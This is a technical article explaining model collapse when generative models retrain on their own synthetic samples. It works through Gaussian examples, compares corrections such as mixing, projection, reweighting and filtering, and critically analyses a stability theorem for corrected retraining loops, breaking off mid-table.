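# Correcting synthetic samples before retraining a generative model: mixing, projection and filtering, and when they reduce error

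## How retraining on generated samples accumulates error

A generative model trains on a collection of examples, such as sentences, pictures of faces or shapes of molecules, and then produces new examples of the same kind. The training examples used to come from people and instruments, but increasingly some come from earlier generative models. Developers sometimes choose these synthetic samples because they are cheap, and sometimes collect them unknowingly from the web, which already contains a great deal of model output. A model that trains on another model's output picks up that model's errors and adds its own, and these errors can compound when the process repeats. Researchers use the term model collapse for growing error or shrinking diversity over successive rounds of retraining.

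### The retraining loop

Statisticians treat real data as draws from an unknown probability distribution, called the target distribution here. A generative model, written p_θ, is an estimate of this distribution with adjustable parameters θ. A bell curve has two parameters, while a large language model has billions. Many training methods search for the θ with the highest likelihood, meaning the θ that makes the training examples most probable.

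A generation is one round of sampling from the current model and retraining on the result. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that starts with a model fitted by maximum likelihood to n real examples. The developer draws λn synthetic samples from this model, where λ is the synthetic-to-real ratio, adds them to the real examples and fits a new model by maximum likelihood to the combined set. The new model supplies the synthetic samples for the next round. The likelihood treats synthetic and real samples alike, so the old model's mistakes count as evidence about the target distribution.

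How the loop behaves depends mostly on what happens to the real data. There are four standard regimes:

- Fully synthetic: after the first round, each training set contains only samples from the previous model.
- Fixed real data plus synthetic: the original real examples stay in every training set, next to samples from earlier models.
- Fresh real data plus synthetic: every round brings newly collected real examples, which make up a real share α of the training set.
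- Accumulation: every round adds synthetic samples to a growing pool that includes the original real data, and nobody deletes anything.

The first three come from *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024). *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that the fourth is the more realistic picture of how training sets grow. Real web crawls blend the last two.

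### Measuring the error

Suppose the target has a true average m, and a sample gives the estimate m̂, which varies from sample to sample. The bias is the systematic part of the error, E[m̂] − m, where E denotes the average over all possible samples. The variance, E[(m̂ − E[m̂])²], measures the random part. The mean squared error, E[(m̂ − m)²], equals the squared bias plus the variance.

In a retraining loop, a random error in round three becomes part of the distribution that round four is trained to copy. Drawing more samples in round four then reproduces that error more accurately rather than averaging it out.

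There are several ways to measure how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from target p to model q is the average, over real data, of log p(x) − log q(x). It measures how much lower the average log-likelihood of real data is under the model than under the target, so with unlimited real data, maximising likelihood minimises the KL divergence. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. The common version, Wasserstein-2, is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance moved.

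These measures can give very different results. If a model has shrunk to a single point at the correct mean, its Wasserstein-2 distance from the target is only one standard deviation, but its KL divergence is infinite because it assigns zero probability to nearly all samples from the target.

Image researchers mostly report the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through a standard image-recognition network, compute the mean and covariance of each set of outputs, and take the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between Gaussians with those means and covariances. A lower FID is better. FID does not change if the mean and covariance of the outputs stay the same, so researchers often also report precision, which measures how realistic the generated images are, and recall, which measures how much of the variety in the real images they cover.

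### Three sources of error

The most basic source of error is that samples are finite. A value with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from a sample of a thousand about 37 percent of the time. If the next model copies the frequencies in that sample, and no real data are added, the missing value can never reappear. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that such a loop must end with all probability on one value. Rare values tend to disappear first, which is why the tails of a distribution come up so often in discussions of collapse.

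A second source is a model family that cannot express the target. A single bell curve will never fit data with two humps, however many examples there are. Perhaps surprisingly, this error does not compound on its own. Once the first model is a bell curve, the second can copy it exactly. Bertrand and colleagues make the point in general form: with unlimited samples, the best model in the family is a fixed point of the loop, meaning that further retraining produces no systematic change. (Shumailov and colleagues also count errors of the training procedure itself, such as the habits of gradient descent.)

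The third source of error is the sampler, which often does not draw from p_θ. Developers of image models routinely use a setting that keeps samples close to the most typical outputs, which improves quality but reduces variety. Diffusion models generate samples by removing noise step by step, but the last steps are numerically unstable, so developers stop slightly early and leave a little noise in the samples.

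Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, isolate the effect of the noise left over when sampling stops early. They assume perfect learning, unlimited samples and a fraction α of real data in every round, and the model still drifts from the target. It converges to a mixture of increasingly blurred copies of the target, in which the copy blurred k+1 times has weight α(1−α)^k. The average number of blurrings is therefore 1/α, or ten when a tenth of the data is real. As α approaches zero, the limit becomes pure Gaussian noise. They also prove that, in this idealised setting, the error no longer compounds if sampling stops later in each round, so that the leftover noise shrinks to zero.

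### The simplest collapse

In a simple example, the target is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the model is also Gaussian, and each round retrains the model only on n samples from the previous round's model. The model family contains the target and sampling is exact, so the only source of error is the finite number of samples.

Maximum likelihood estimates the mean by the sample average x̄, and the variance by the average of (xᵢ − x̄)². That second estimate comes out too small, because x̄ sits in the middle of the very sample whose spread it is helping to measure. Around the true mean, the squared deviations would average σ². Measuring around x̄ instead loses the variance of x̄ itself, which is σ²/n. The expected estimate is therefore

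σ² − σ²/n = ((n−1)/n) σ².

The next model is fitted to samples from the narrower curve, so the expected variance shrinks by the same fraction again. After T rounds it is ((n−1)/n)^T σ². With n = 100, a single round reduces the expected variance by 1 percent, which is too little to notice, but after 100 rounds only 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, remains. With n = 1,000, about 90 percent would remain after 100 rounds, so larger samples slow the decline but do not stop it.

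As the distribution narrows, each round also moves its mean by a random step whose variance is 1/n of the current variance. After 100 rounds, these steps add up to an expected squared displacement of about 0.63σ², exactly the variance the distribution is expected to have lost. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove the same identity for loops that accumulate data and include real samples.

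Dividing by n−1 instead of n makes the variance estimate unbiased, which slows collapse but doesn't prevent it. The expected variance stays at σ², yet Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. Both are true because sampling error multiplies the variance by a random factor each round, and equal percentage losses and gains don't cancel. For example, a ten percent loss followed by a ten percent gain leaves 99 percent. With n = 100, the median run retains only about 36 percent of its variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at σ². Under maximum likelihood, which divides by n, the median falls to about 13 percent and the average to about 37 percent. Estimator bias therefore makes collapse worse, as *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) also reports for several other distributions.

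By the same theorem, the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the target also grows without limit. The growth comes from the wandering mean, because lost spread can contribute only a bounded amount. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that readers tend to blame the vanishing tails instead.

### What keeping real data changes

If samples accumulate instead of replacing earlier ones, the new batch in round k is only 1/k of the pool, so the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(nk²) instead of 1 − 1/n. Over infinitely many rounds, the product of these factors converges to sin(π/√n)/(π/√n). *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites this limit from earlier work by Kazdan and colleagues. For n = 100, accumulation preserves 98.4 percent of the original variance in expectation, while replacement leaves 37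 percent after a hundred rounds and eventually none.

Keeping the original real data in every round similarly stops the error from growing without limit. If each round fits the original n real examples together with n new synthetic ones, the squared error of the mean settles about a third above σ²/n, the error from the real examples alone. The estimate is still worse than it would be without the synthetic samples. This distinction between keeping error bounded and reducing it recurs throughout the literature.

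Fresh real data can reduce the error further because each round adds new information about the target. Turgeman and Tirer study a pool that accumulates real and synthetic data without labels. They prove that any fixed positive share of real data eventually drives the error to zero. With batches of constant size, the share can even shrink like 1/log t over rounds t, but 1/√t is too fast.

Convergence can be slow when little of the data is real. If more than half of each batch is real, the squared error of the mean falls like 1/t after t rounds, the best possible rate. If the real share α is below one half, the squared error falls only like t^(−2α). With a real share of a tenth, halving it takes 32 times as many rounds instead of twice as many. A developer who can tell real examples from synthetic ones can improve on this by choosing how much weight the real examples get.

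### From the early experiments to the present

The findings that made model collapse widely known date from 2023 and 2024. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then had each model generate the training text for its successor. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. Fine-tuning on real text lowered it from 115 to 34. Later models did worse. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' reading of the original preprint, perplexity rose and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. When each round kept a random tenth of the original data, performance degraded only slightly.

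The generated text also drifted toward sequences that the first model rated as highly probable, while a small part became so odd that the first model would hardly ever have produced it. Some of the drift may have come from generating the text by beam search, which looks for probable continuations and so favours typical text from the start.

Alemohammad and colleagues worked with images and trained every model from scratch. In the fully synthetic loop, FID rose while precision and recall fell, and one diffusion model's handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth generation. Biasing the sampling toward quality kept the digits readable, but variety disappeared faster and FID still rose. When fresh real data was added in each round, performance settled at a level that did not depend on the quality of the first model. Modest amounts of synthetic data improved performance in this loop because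 they carried information from real examples used in earlier rounds, but too much synthetic data did harm when the sampling was biased.

A single round of retraining can degrade even a strong model. In *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024) took a diffusion model trained on 1.28 million real images and fine-tuned it on 1.5 million images it had generated. Its FID worsened from 2.56 to 6.07.

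Studies disagreed about whether keeping real data from round to round prevents the decline. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed real dataset only delays it. Bertrand and colleagues proved that retraining stays near the best model if the first model is good enough and the proportion of real data is high enough. In their experiments on faces, an even mix of real and synthetic images gave about the same quality as real images alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues then directly compared replacing earlier data with accumulating it, using small language models trained on children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, but they served as real data because they came from the distribution to be learned. Test error rose when data were replaced and stayed level or fell when they accumulated. Error still rose, though more slowly, with all-synthetic datasets of the same growing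 size, so the advantage of accumulation did not come only from having more data. For an image model trained on faces, error rose slowly even with accumulation.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as model collapse, a term for which Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one face-generation experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues kept a fixed real dataset and added synthetic data each round. FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the model had become worse than one trained only on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most severe predictions unrealistically assume that developers discard all earlier data each round.

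Papers differ in how pessimistic they are about model collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as inevitable without real data, possible even with a small proportion of synthetic data, and generally irreversible. They recommend a synthetic share of at most 10 percent for safety-critical work and up to 90 percent for low-risk creative work, but do not derive either figure. "Irreversible" seems too strong when fresh real data keep arriving, because the quality of the first model then stops mattering. The warning about small proportions is right if collapse means any loss relative to training on real data alone. If collapse means only error that grows without limit, the warning is wrong, at least for Gaussians.

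Xie and Hu are more convincing about the remedies. Most of them rely on keeping enough real data in the training set, and good real data are scarce and expensive. The alternative is to correct the synthetic samples before training on them. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) gave early evidence that this can stabilise repeated retraining.

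## What counts as a correction, and what it means to reduce error

A corrector is any procedure that alters, reweights or selects synthetic samples after a developer has drawn them from the current model and before retraining starts. In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, Gillman and colleagues add this step to the loop of Bertrand and colleagues. Each of the λn synthetic samples passes through a correction function before joining the real examples, and the latest model then trains further on the combined set. If the correction function returns its input unchanged, the loop is ordinary retraining with synthetic data. Gillman and colleagues also count fresh human-made data as a special case of correction.

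### Five operations on the same points

Suppose the target is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the current model has produced the points −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Their mean of 0.5 is too high and their variance of 0.5 is too low.

Mixing replaces the distribution of samples with a weighted average of that distribution and a reference model that estimates the target. For example, a developer could toss a fair coin for each point, keep the point on heads, and replace it with a draw from the reference on tails. This corresponds to a correction strength of γ = 1, because a share γ/(1+γ) of the corrected distribution comes from the reference. If the reference equals the target, a corrected point has mean 0.25 and variance 0.81.

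A corrector can also move individual samples. A developer who knows only that the target has mean 0 can subtract 0.5 from every point, which gives −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. This corrects the mean and leaves the variance at 0.5. The shift is a projection because no other set of five points with mean 0 is closer to the original five.

Reweighting leaves the points where they are and changes how much each one counts in training. Weights of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent, from the lowest point to the highest, also bring the mean to 0, but the variance drops to 0.375. Other weights can keep the mean at 0 and give a larger variance, but never more than 0.75, so none can repair both errors. The limit exists because there are no points below −0.5, and reweighting cannot add points in a region that the model has stopped producing.

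In filtering, a verifier accepts or rejects each sample. A verifier that rejects anything more than 1.2 from 0 would remove the point at 1.5, leaving four points with mean 0.25 and variance 0.31. Filtering is the special case of reweighting in which every weight is either zero or one, so it has the same limitation.

Finally, the developer can change the generator itself, for example through the sampling temperature T. Sampling at temperature T raises the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and then rescales them, which multiplies the variance of a Gaussian by T. Sampling a model with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5 at temperature 2 therefore gives the correct variance of 1 but leaves the mean at the wrong value. Changing the temperature is not strictly a correction, because it happens before there are any samples to correct, but it serves the same purpose. According to *Mitigating Model Collapse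 through Dreaming Learning* (2026), repeated training on samples drawn at temperatures below 1 sharpens a model until each step of a sequence fully determines the next. The paper proposes adding a training loss on sequences drawn at a temperature above 1.

### Likelier samples and closer distributions

Gillman and colleagues describe their correction function as one that makes a data point more likely under the target distribution, but their theorems concern a function that brings the whole distribution of samples closer to the best model. These two aims are easy to confuse and can conflict.

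Samples from a standard Gaussian target already match it. Moving them all to 0, where the density is highest, raises their average log-density from −1.42 to −0.92. It also reduces their variance from 1 to 0, so a model that learned from the moved samples would produce only zeros.

Smaller moves cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Halving every sample raises the average log-density to −1.04 and cuts the variance to 0.25. If the samples had started too spread out, with variance 4, halving them would have matched the target exactly. Pulling samples toward likely values thus helps up to a point and then does harm. The likelihood keeps rising even after that point, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop.

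The reason is visible in the KL divergence from the corrected distribution q to the target p, which averages over generated samples instead of real ones:

KL(q‖p) = −H(q) − E_q[log p(x)]

Here H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out it is. Making samples more likely under the target raises E_q[log p(x)], but this reduces the divergence only if the entropy falls by less than E_q[log p(x)] rises.

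The five operations above illustrate the conflict. The distance in the table is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, computed from the means and variances as in FID.

| | Mean | Variance | Squared distance from target | Average log-density under target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from the target | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.42 |
| Uncorrected points | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | −1.29 |
| Mixing (γ = 1) | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.07 | −1.36 |
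| Moving each point by −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | −1.17 |
| Reweighting | 0 | 0.375 | 0.15 | −1.11 |
| Filtering | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.26 | −1.11 |
| Sampling at temperature 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −1.54 |

Mixing comes closest to the target even though it makes the samples less likely on average. Filtering is the furthest of the five from the target, although its samples tie for the likeliest. The uncorrected samples were already likelier than real data because the model had lost some of its spread.

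The conflict gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. Draws from a standard Gaussian in D dimensions concentrate in a thin shell about √D from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre (*StressDream*, 2026). In 100 dimensions the shell has radius 10, and fewer than one draw in ten trillion lands within 5 of the centre. So few land there, despite the much higher density, because the region's volume is tiny compared with the shell's.

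Something similar happens with images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that steers diffusion models toward their most probable images. It produced blurry pictures or cartoon-like drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons. They also blurred photographs of faces and found that blurring always raised the likelihood, and that stronger blurring raised it more. These likelihoods are the model's estimates, and the true density of photographs is unknown. But a practical corrector would have to rely on such estimates, and if it maximised them, the next model would be trained on blurred faces.

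Some remedies for collapse do the opposite and put less emphasis on highly probable examples in training. The language models of Shumailov and colleagues drifted toward highly probable text, which suggests that this is needed. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a training loss that ignores tokens, the word fragments that a language model predicts, when the model is already highly confident of them. With this loss, models tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. Xie and Hu recommend a related method, which gives extra weight to examples from regions where a reference density is low.

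Favouring unlikely samples is no safer as a general rule. The models of Shumailov and colleagues also produced some very odd text, and giving rare samples extra weight would amplify those errors. The right weight depends on whether the model produces a given kind of sample more or less often than the target does, and the target's density alone is not enough to determine that.

In an appendix, Gillman and colleagues address the gap between their description and their theorems. They call a function that moves individual points "valid" if, as the number of samples grows, the distribution of the moved points approaches a mixture of the current model and the best model. Moving every point to 0 is not valid, because no mixture of two Gaussians with positive variance puts all its probability on one value. Their example of a valid function draws new points from the mixture and assigns them to the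 old points at random, which can move a sample from the centre to the tail. It also requires complete knowledge of the target, so it shows that valid functions exist, but not that any practical corrector is valid.

### Where the corrector's knowledge comes from

A useful correction needs information that the model has not learned, and sampling more from the model does not supply it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that when every round after the first trains only on the previous model's output, larger samples can bring the expected error arbitrarily close to that of the first model, but never below it.

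Physical laws are one source of corrections. A physics simulator can lift an animated foot out of the floor, but it contains no information about how often people crawl, jump or wave. Such rules exclude impossible samples and leave the frequencies of the possible ones to the model. This may explain a failure that Gillman and colleagues show on their project page. After training on only 64 real motions, their corrected loop produced nearly identical motions each time it received the same prompt. With 2,794 real motions, the results varied.

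A model trained on more data carries information about frequencies, but it also has errors of its own. It can serve as the reference for mixing or as a verifier. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that repeated retraining on verified samples converges to the verifier's own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

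Human judgement is a third source, but a model corrected this way may learn something other than the target, because people who choose among generated images mostly choose what they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) represents these preferences as a numerical reward. If a model retrains only on the samples people choose, its expected reward rises to the maximum and the variance of the reward vanishes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), the simulated users liked airplanes best among the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and the model produced more airplanes over successive rounds. This is a success if the developer wants to please those users, but a growing error if the target is CIFAR-10 itself, where airplanes make up a tenth of the images. In the same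 experiments, malicious curation steadily lowered the reward, even when a limited amount of real data was added.

More real data is the only source of correction that comes directly from the target distribution. It reflects every aspect of that distribution, including frequencies and rare cases, but a small sample is noisy and a large one is expensive to collect.

All of this also assumes that the developer can intervene. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that existing remedies require control of the loop, knowledge of the generator, or labels. Someone training on a web crawl may have none of these, and has to find the synthetic samples before correcting them.

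### Three baselines

Whether a correction reduces error depends on the comparison. Researchers use three baselines:

- Uncorrected retraining is the same loop, with the same amount of synthetic data but no corrector.
- Training on the real data alone means discarding the synthetic samples and using every real example available by that round.
- The first-generation model is the one trained on the initial real data, before any synthetic samples enter the loop.

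If no new real data arrive and the first-generation model has finished training, it is the same as the model trained on the real data alone. Otherwise the two can differ a great deal. In the experiment with 64 motions, Gillman and colleagues trained the first-generation model on 78 batches, then continued for 50 rounds of 16 batches, or 800 more. Their baseline trained on the real data alone received the same extra batches and improved considerably. A corrected loop could therefore beat the first-generation model just by training for longer. The more informative result is that correction gave lower and steadier FID scores than uncorrected retraining, but generally worse scores than training on the real data alone. After many rounds the corrected loop became competitive with that baseline but did not clearly overtake it.

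Turgeman and Tirer found a similar split without any corrector. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with a growing pool of real and generated images. Whenever each batch contained some fresh real images, every later model had a better FID than the first-generation model. The fresh real images produced this improvement. Discarding the generated images would have improved the final FID further, and by far more when they made up three quarters of each batch than one quarter. In a Gaussian simulation with a pool of a million points, 90 to 95 percent of them synthetic, the estimated mean was only about as accurate as one computed from a thousandth of the pool's real points.

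A corrector can give a lower error than uncorrected retraining but a higher error than fitting the real data alone. In the earlier Gaussian loop, for example, each round fits the same n real examples together with n new synthetic ones. If the variance σ² is known, the squared error of uncorrected retraining settles at 1.33σ²/n, compared with σ²/n for the real data alone.

Suppose a corrector shifts each synthetic batch so that its average moves halfway toward the average of the real examples. After this shift and pooling with the real data, the model's deviation from the real average is a quarter of the sum of the old deviation and the new sampling noise. The variance of this deviation settles at (1/16)/(1 − 1/16), or one fifteenth, of σ²/n. The total error is therefore about 1.07 times σ²/n, which is much better than uncorrected retraining and slightly worse than using the real data alone.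 A stronger shift can at best match the real data alone, with an error of exactly σ²/n, when the synthetic average moves all the way and so repeats the real average.

If the corrector instead moves the synthetic average halfway toward the true mean, the error settles at 0.51 times σ²/n, about half the error from training on the real data alone. The shift is no stronger than before, but it uses information that the real examples do not contain.

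If the corrector relies on a reference model trained on a larger real dataset, and the developer could have used that dataset directly, then a fair real-data baseline includes it too. Otherwise we would credit the correction for the benefit of the additional data. Yi and colleagues start from an image model trained on 500 real handwritten digits and also show one trained on all 60,000 as an upper bound, which makes the comparison easy to judge.

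Whether a correction appears to reduce error also depends on the round at which the errors are compared. When Turgeman and Tirer started a Gaussian loop with 20 real points and added 10 points per round, one of them real, the squared error of the mean rose 25 percent above the first-generation model's before it began to fall. Comparing averages over many runs can also mislead. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that developers of large language models can afford only one run, so they need to know how likely it is to go wrong.

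## Mixing with an ideal reference model

*Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (Gillman et al.) analyses mixing with an ideal reference, the best model in the family. No developer has this model, because finding it is the purpose of training. But the ideal case is simple enough to solve, and it gives an idea of how much mixing could achieve.

### The corrected distribution and the loop

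Let p_model be the current model, and let p_best be the member of the family with the highest average log-likelihood on unlimited real data. A correction of strength γ replaces p_model by

p_corrected(x) = (p_model(x) + γ·p_best(x)) / (1 + γ).

With γ = 0, the correction changes nothing. With γ = 1, half of the corrected distribution comes from p_best, and with γ = 3, three quarters does. As γ goes to infinity, the corrected distribution approaches p_best.

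Subtracting p_best(x) from both sides shows that the corrected density differs from p_best by 1/(1+γ) times the original difference, at every x. So every γ above zero brings the samples closer to the best model. The corrected distribution is closer to p_best than to p_model only when γ is greater than 1. With γ = 0.5, for example, it is still closer to p_model, but a third of the original difference is gone. An appendix to the paper wrongly states that correction improves the estimate only when γ is greater than 1, although the algebra below that statement contains the factor 1/(1+γ).

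The formula averages densities, so mixing two Gaussians with distant means gives a distribution with two peaks. Gillman and colleagues loosely describe the result as an average Gaussian that lies between the two. The developer gets a single Gaussian only at the retraining step, by fitting one mean and one variance to all the samples.

As before, each round continues training the latest model on the n real examples and λn corrected samples. In the theory, this finds the parameters θ that maximise

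(average log p_θ over the real examples) + λ · (average log p_θ over the corrected samples).

Fine-tuning makes small adjustments to the current parameters, so the theory requires only a nearby maximum, not the highest one overall.

As in the uncorrected loop, the best model is a fixed point when samples are unlimited. If the current model is already p_best, mixing it with p_best changes nothing, so the corrected samples also come from p_best. By definition, p_best maximises the average log-likelihood of real data within the family, and like any distribution, it maximises the average log-likelihood of its own samples. Both terms of the training objective therefore peak at the same parameters, θ*. This does not show how much of an error survives each round if the model starts slightly away from θ*.

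### Why correction divides the rate by 1+γ

Consider a Gaussian model with known variance, whose mean is off by d. For every real example, the training set contains λ corrected samples, and λ/(1+γ) of these come from the current model. The current model therefore supplies a share

λ / ((1+λ)(1+γ))

of the training set. All the other data have the correct mean. With unlimited samples, the new model's mean equals the mean of the training set, so its error is this share times d. If λ = 0.4, the error shrinks to 2/7 of its size in each round without correction, and to 1/7 with γ = 1.

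Similar reasoning works for other families when the error is small. Let A be the matrix of second derivatives of the average log-likelihood of real data at θ*, and let C be the same matrix for data drawn from p_best. Suppose the current parameters are θ* + d and the next ones are θ* + d′. At the new parameters the slope of the training objective must be zero, and this slope is the sum of three contributions:

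- The real examples contribute A d′, because their likelihood peaks at θ*.
- The corrected samples that come from p_best contribute λ · γ/(1+γ) · C d′, because their likelihood also peaks at θ*.
- The corrected samples that come from the current model contribute λ · 1/(1+γ) · C (d′ − d), because their likelihood peaks at θ* + d.

Setting the sum to zero gives

(A + λC) d′ = λC d / (1+γ).

The factor 1/(1+γ) appears because the old error d enters only through the samples from the current model, which make up that share of the corrected data. If the family contains the target, then A = C and the error is multiplied by exactly λ/((1+λ)(1+γ)) each round, as it was for the Gaussian mean.

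### The stability theorem

The uncorrected version of the theorem, with γ = 0, comes from Bertrand and colleagues. Gillman and colleagues keep the structure of that proof and add the correction. Both versions rest on three assumptions:

- Curvature: the average log-likelihood of real data has a proper peak at θ*, with a curvature of at least c > 0 in every direction. (Both papers call this constant α.)
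- Smoothness: near θ*, the second derivatives of log p_θ(x) with respect to the parameters change by at most L times the distance that x moves.
- Sampling error: with probability at least 1 − δ, one round with finite samples ends within a distance τ of where unlimited samples would have led. Here τ = e + (a/√n)·√log(b/δ), where a and b are constants and e allows for imperfect optimisation.

The Wasserstein distance between p_best and the target, ε, is zero if the family can express the target. Replacing real data with samples from p_best changes the second derivatives by at most εL, so the likelihood's curvature differs between the two kinds of data by at most εL/c, relative to c. For a Gaussian with known variance, L is zero because the second derivative with respect to the mean is the same at every x. The rate for the mean is then exact even if the target is not Gaussian.

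The theorem holds if the first model starts close enough to θ* and

λ(1 + εL/c) < (1+γ)/(2+γ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the parameters after t rounds satisfy

‖θ_t − θ*‖ ≤ τ_t (1 + r + r² + … + r^t) + r^t ‖θ_0 − θ*‖,

where

r = ρ/(1+γ) and ρ = λ(1 + εL/c) / (1 − λ(1 + εL/c)).

The last term is what remains of the first model's error. The other term bounds the accumulated noise. Each round adds at most τ_t, and a fraction r of the noise from earlier rounds remains, so the total never exceeds τ_t/(1−r). Here τ_t is τ computed with δ/t in place of δ, which makes the bound on sampling error hold in all t rounds at once. As t increases, τ_t grows only like the square root of a logarithm.

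For example, if λ = 0.4 and εL/c = 0.1, then λ(1 + εL/c) = 0.44 and ρ = 0.44/0.56, or about 0.79. Correction lowers the rate r to 0.39 with γ = 1 and to 0.20 with γ = 3. The largest possible multiple of τ_t falls from 4.7 without correction to 1.6 with γ = 1 and 1.2 with γ = 3.

Gillman and colleagues describe the corrected loop as "exponentially more stable", which is true of the last term. After ten rounds, 9 percent of the first model's error could remain without correction, but less than 0.01 percent with γ = 1. Correction reduces the noise term by a factor of only about three in this example. Even with unlimited correction, the bound never falls below τ_t, the error that a single round can add. Since the first model's error soon becomes negligible in either loop, the noise term matters more in practice.

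### The Gaussian experiment

Gillman and colleagues test the theorem on a known target, a two-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in each direction. They fit the first model to 50 real points. In each round after that, with λ = 0.5, they draw 25 synthetic points and estimate their density. The corrector mixes this density with the true target density and draws 25 corrected points from the mixture. The next model takes its mean and covariance from the enlarged dataset. Synthetic points build up slowly in this dataset over the rounds to imitate fine-tuning.

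The results appear only as a graph of the Wasserstein distance between model and target. Stronger correction gave lower and steadier distances in later rounds, and even a very small γ improved on no correction.

A simplified version of the loop shows how large the gains should be. Suppose the variance σ² is known, no synthetic points build up, and each round fits the same 50 real points together with 25 new draws from the corrected distribution. The real points make up two thirds of the data, and the current model supplies a share s = 1/(3(1+γ)). The squared error of each coordinate of the mean then settles at about

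(4/9)/(1−s)² + (2/9)/(1−s²)

times σ²/50, which is the error from the real points alone. The first part comes from the sampling error of the 50 real points and the second from the sampling error of the corrected ones.

| Correction strength γ | Squared error, as a multiple of the error from real data alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 0.67 |

In this calculation, mixing gives a lower error than uncorrected retraining at every correction strength, and a lower error than the real data alone once γ exceeds about 0.4. It does so because the corrector keeps drawing new points from the target distribution. With γ = 1, about half of the 25 corrected points in each round are new draws, so after four rounds the corrector has drawn about 50, as many as the real dataset contains. A developer who saved those draws and discarded the synthetic points would then have 100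 points from the target and an error of 0.5 on the same scale, which is lower than mixing reaches at any correction strength.

### Lower bounds on paper and lower errors

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, and this bound is smaller when γ is above zero. Gillman and colleagues conclude from this that "any amount of correction outperforms" none, but a smaller upper bound for one loop does not prove that its error is smaller.

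The comparison also uses the same constants a, b and e for both loops, although the assumptions do not guarantee that they are equal. In an appendix, Gillman and colleagues try to derive the sampling assumption for corrected loops from the one that Bertrand and colleagues made for uncorrected loops. The derivation leaves an extra term that depends on how far the parameters may be from θ* and does not shrink as n grows. Gillman and colleagues treat this term as part of the optimisation error.

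The claim is better supported than its proof. With unlimited samples and a small starting error, the equation for d′ is exact to first order, so correction divides the error remaining after one round by 1+γ. In the simplified Gaussian loop, the average error falls steadily as γ rises, although in a single run the error can rise with γ by chance.

The bounds don't show how much correction reduces error. Without correction, the theorem requires λ to be strictly below one half even when the family fits perfectly, so it gives no guarantee for the uncorrected loop in the Gaussian experiment, which uses λ = 0.5. Yet in the simplified version, uncorrected retraining is stable and its squared error is only 25 percent above that of the real data alone. Anyone who judged the benefit of correction from the bounds would wrongly conclude that retraining fails without it.

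### How much synthetic data the loop tolerates

For a model family that fits perfectly, the theorem's condition allows λ up to 1/2 without correction, up to 2/3 with γ = 1, and up to 1 as γ grows without limit. Gillman and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of correction, which can double the permitted amount of synthetic data. However, the limit of 1 must come from the method of proof. With unlimited correction, every corrected sample comes from p_best, so the current model has no influence on its successor and there is no loop to become unstable.

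It enters where the proof bounds the inverse of A + λC. Near θ* the likelihoods of the real and the synthetic data curve in the same direction, so their curvatures add, and for a perfect fit the update contains the factor 1/(1+λ). The proof uses only the sizes of the two terms, as if they might partly cancel, and so gets 1/(1−λ), which at λ = 0.4 is 1.67 instead of 0.71.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues removed most of this slack in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They prove that the uncorrected loop is stable with unlimited samples if εL < c and λ < c/(2εL). With εL/c = 0.1, this raises the limit on λ from 0.45 to 5, and the limit disappears altogether as the fit becomes perfect. Their bound on the uncorrected rate is

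λ(1 + εL/c) / (1 + λ(1 − εL/c)).

The factor 1/(1+γ) appears unchanged in this bound because it multiplies the whole update. The table compares the two bounds for the earlier example, with λ = 0.4 and εL/c = 0.1.

| γ | Rate, Gillman and colleagues | Largest multiple of the noise | Rate, sharper bound | Largest multiple of the noise |
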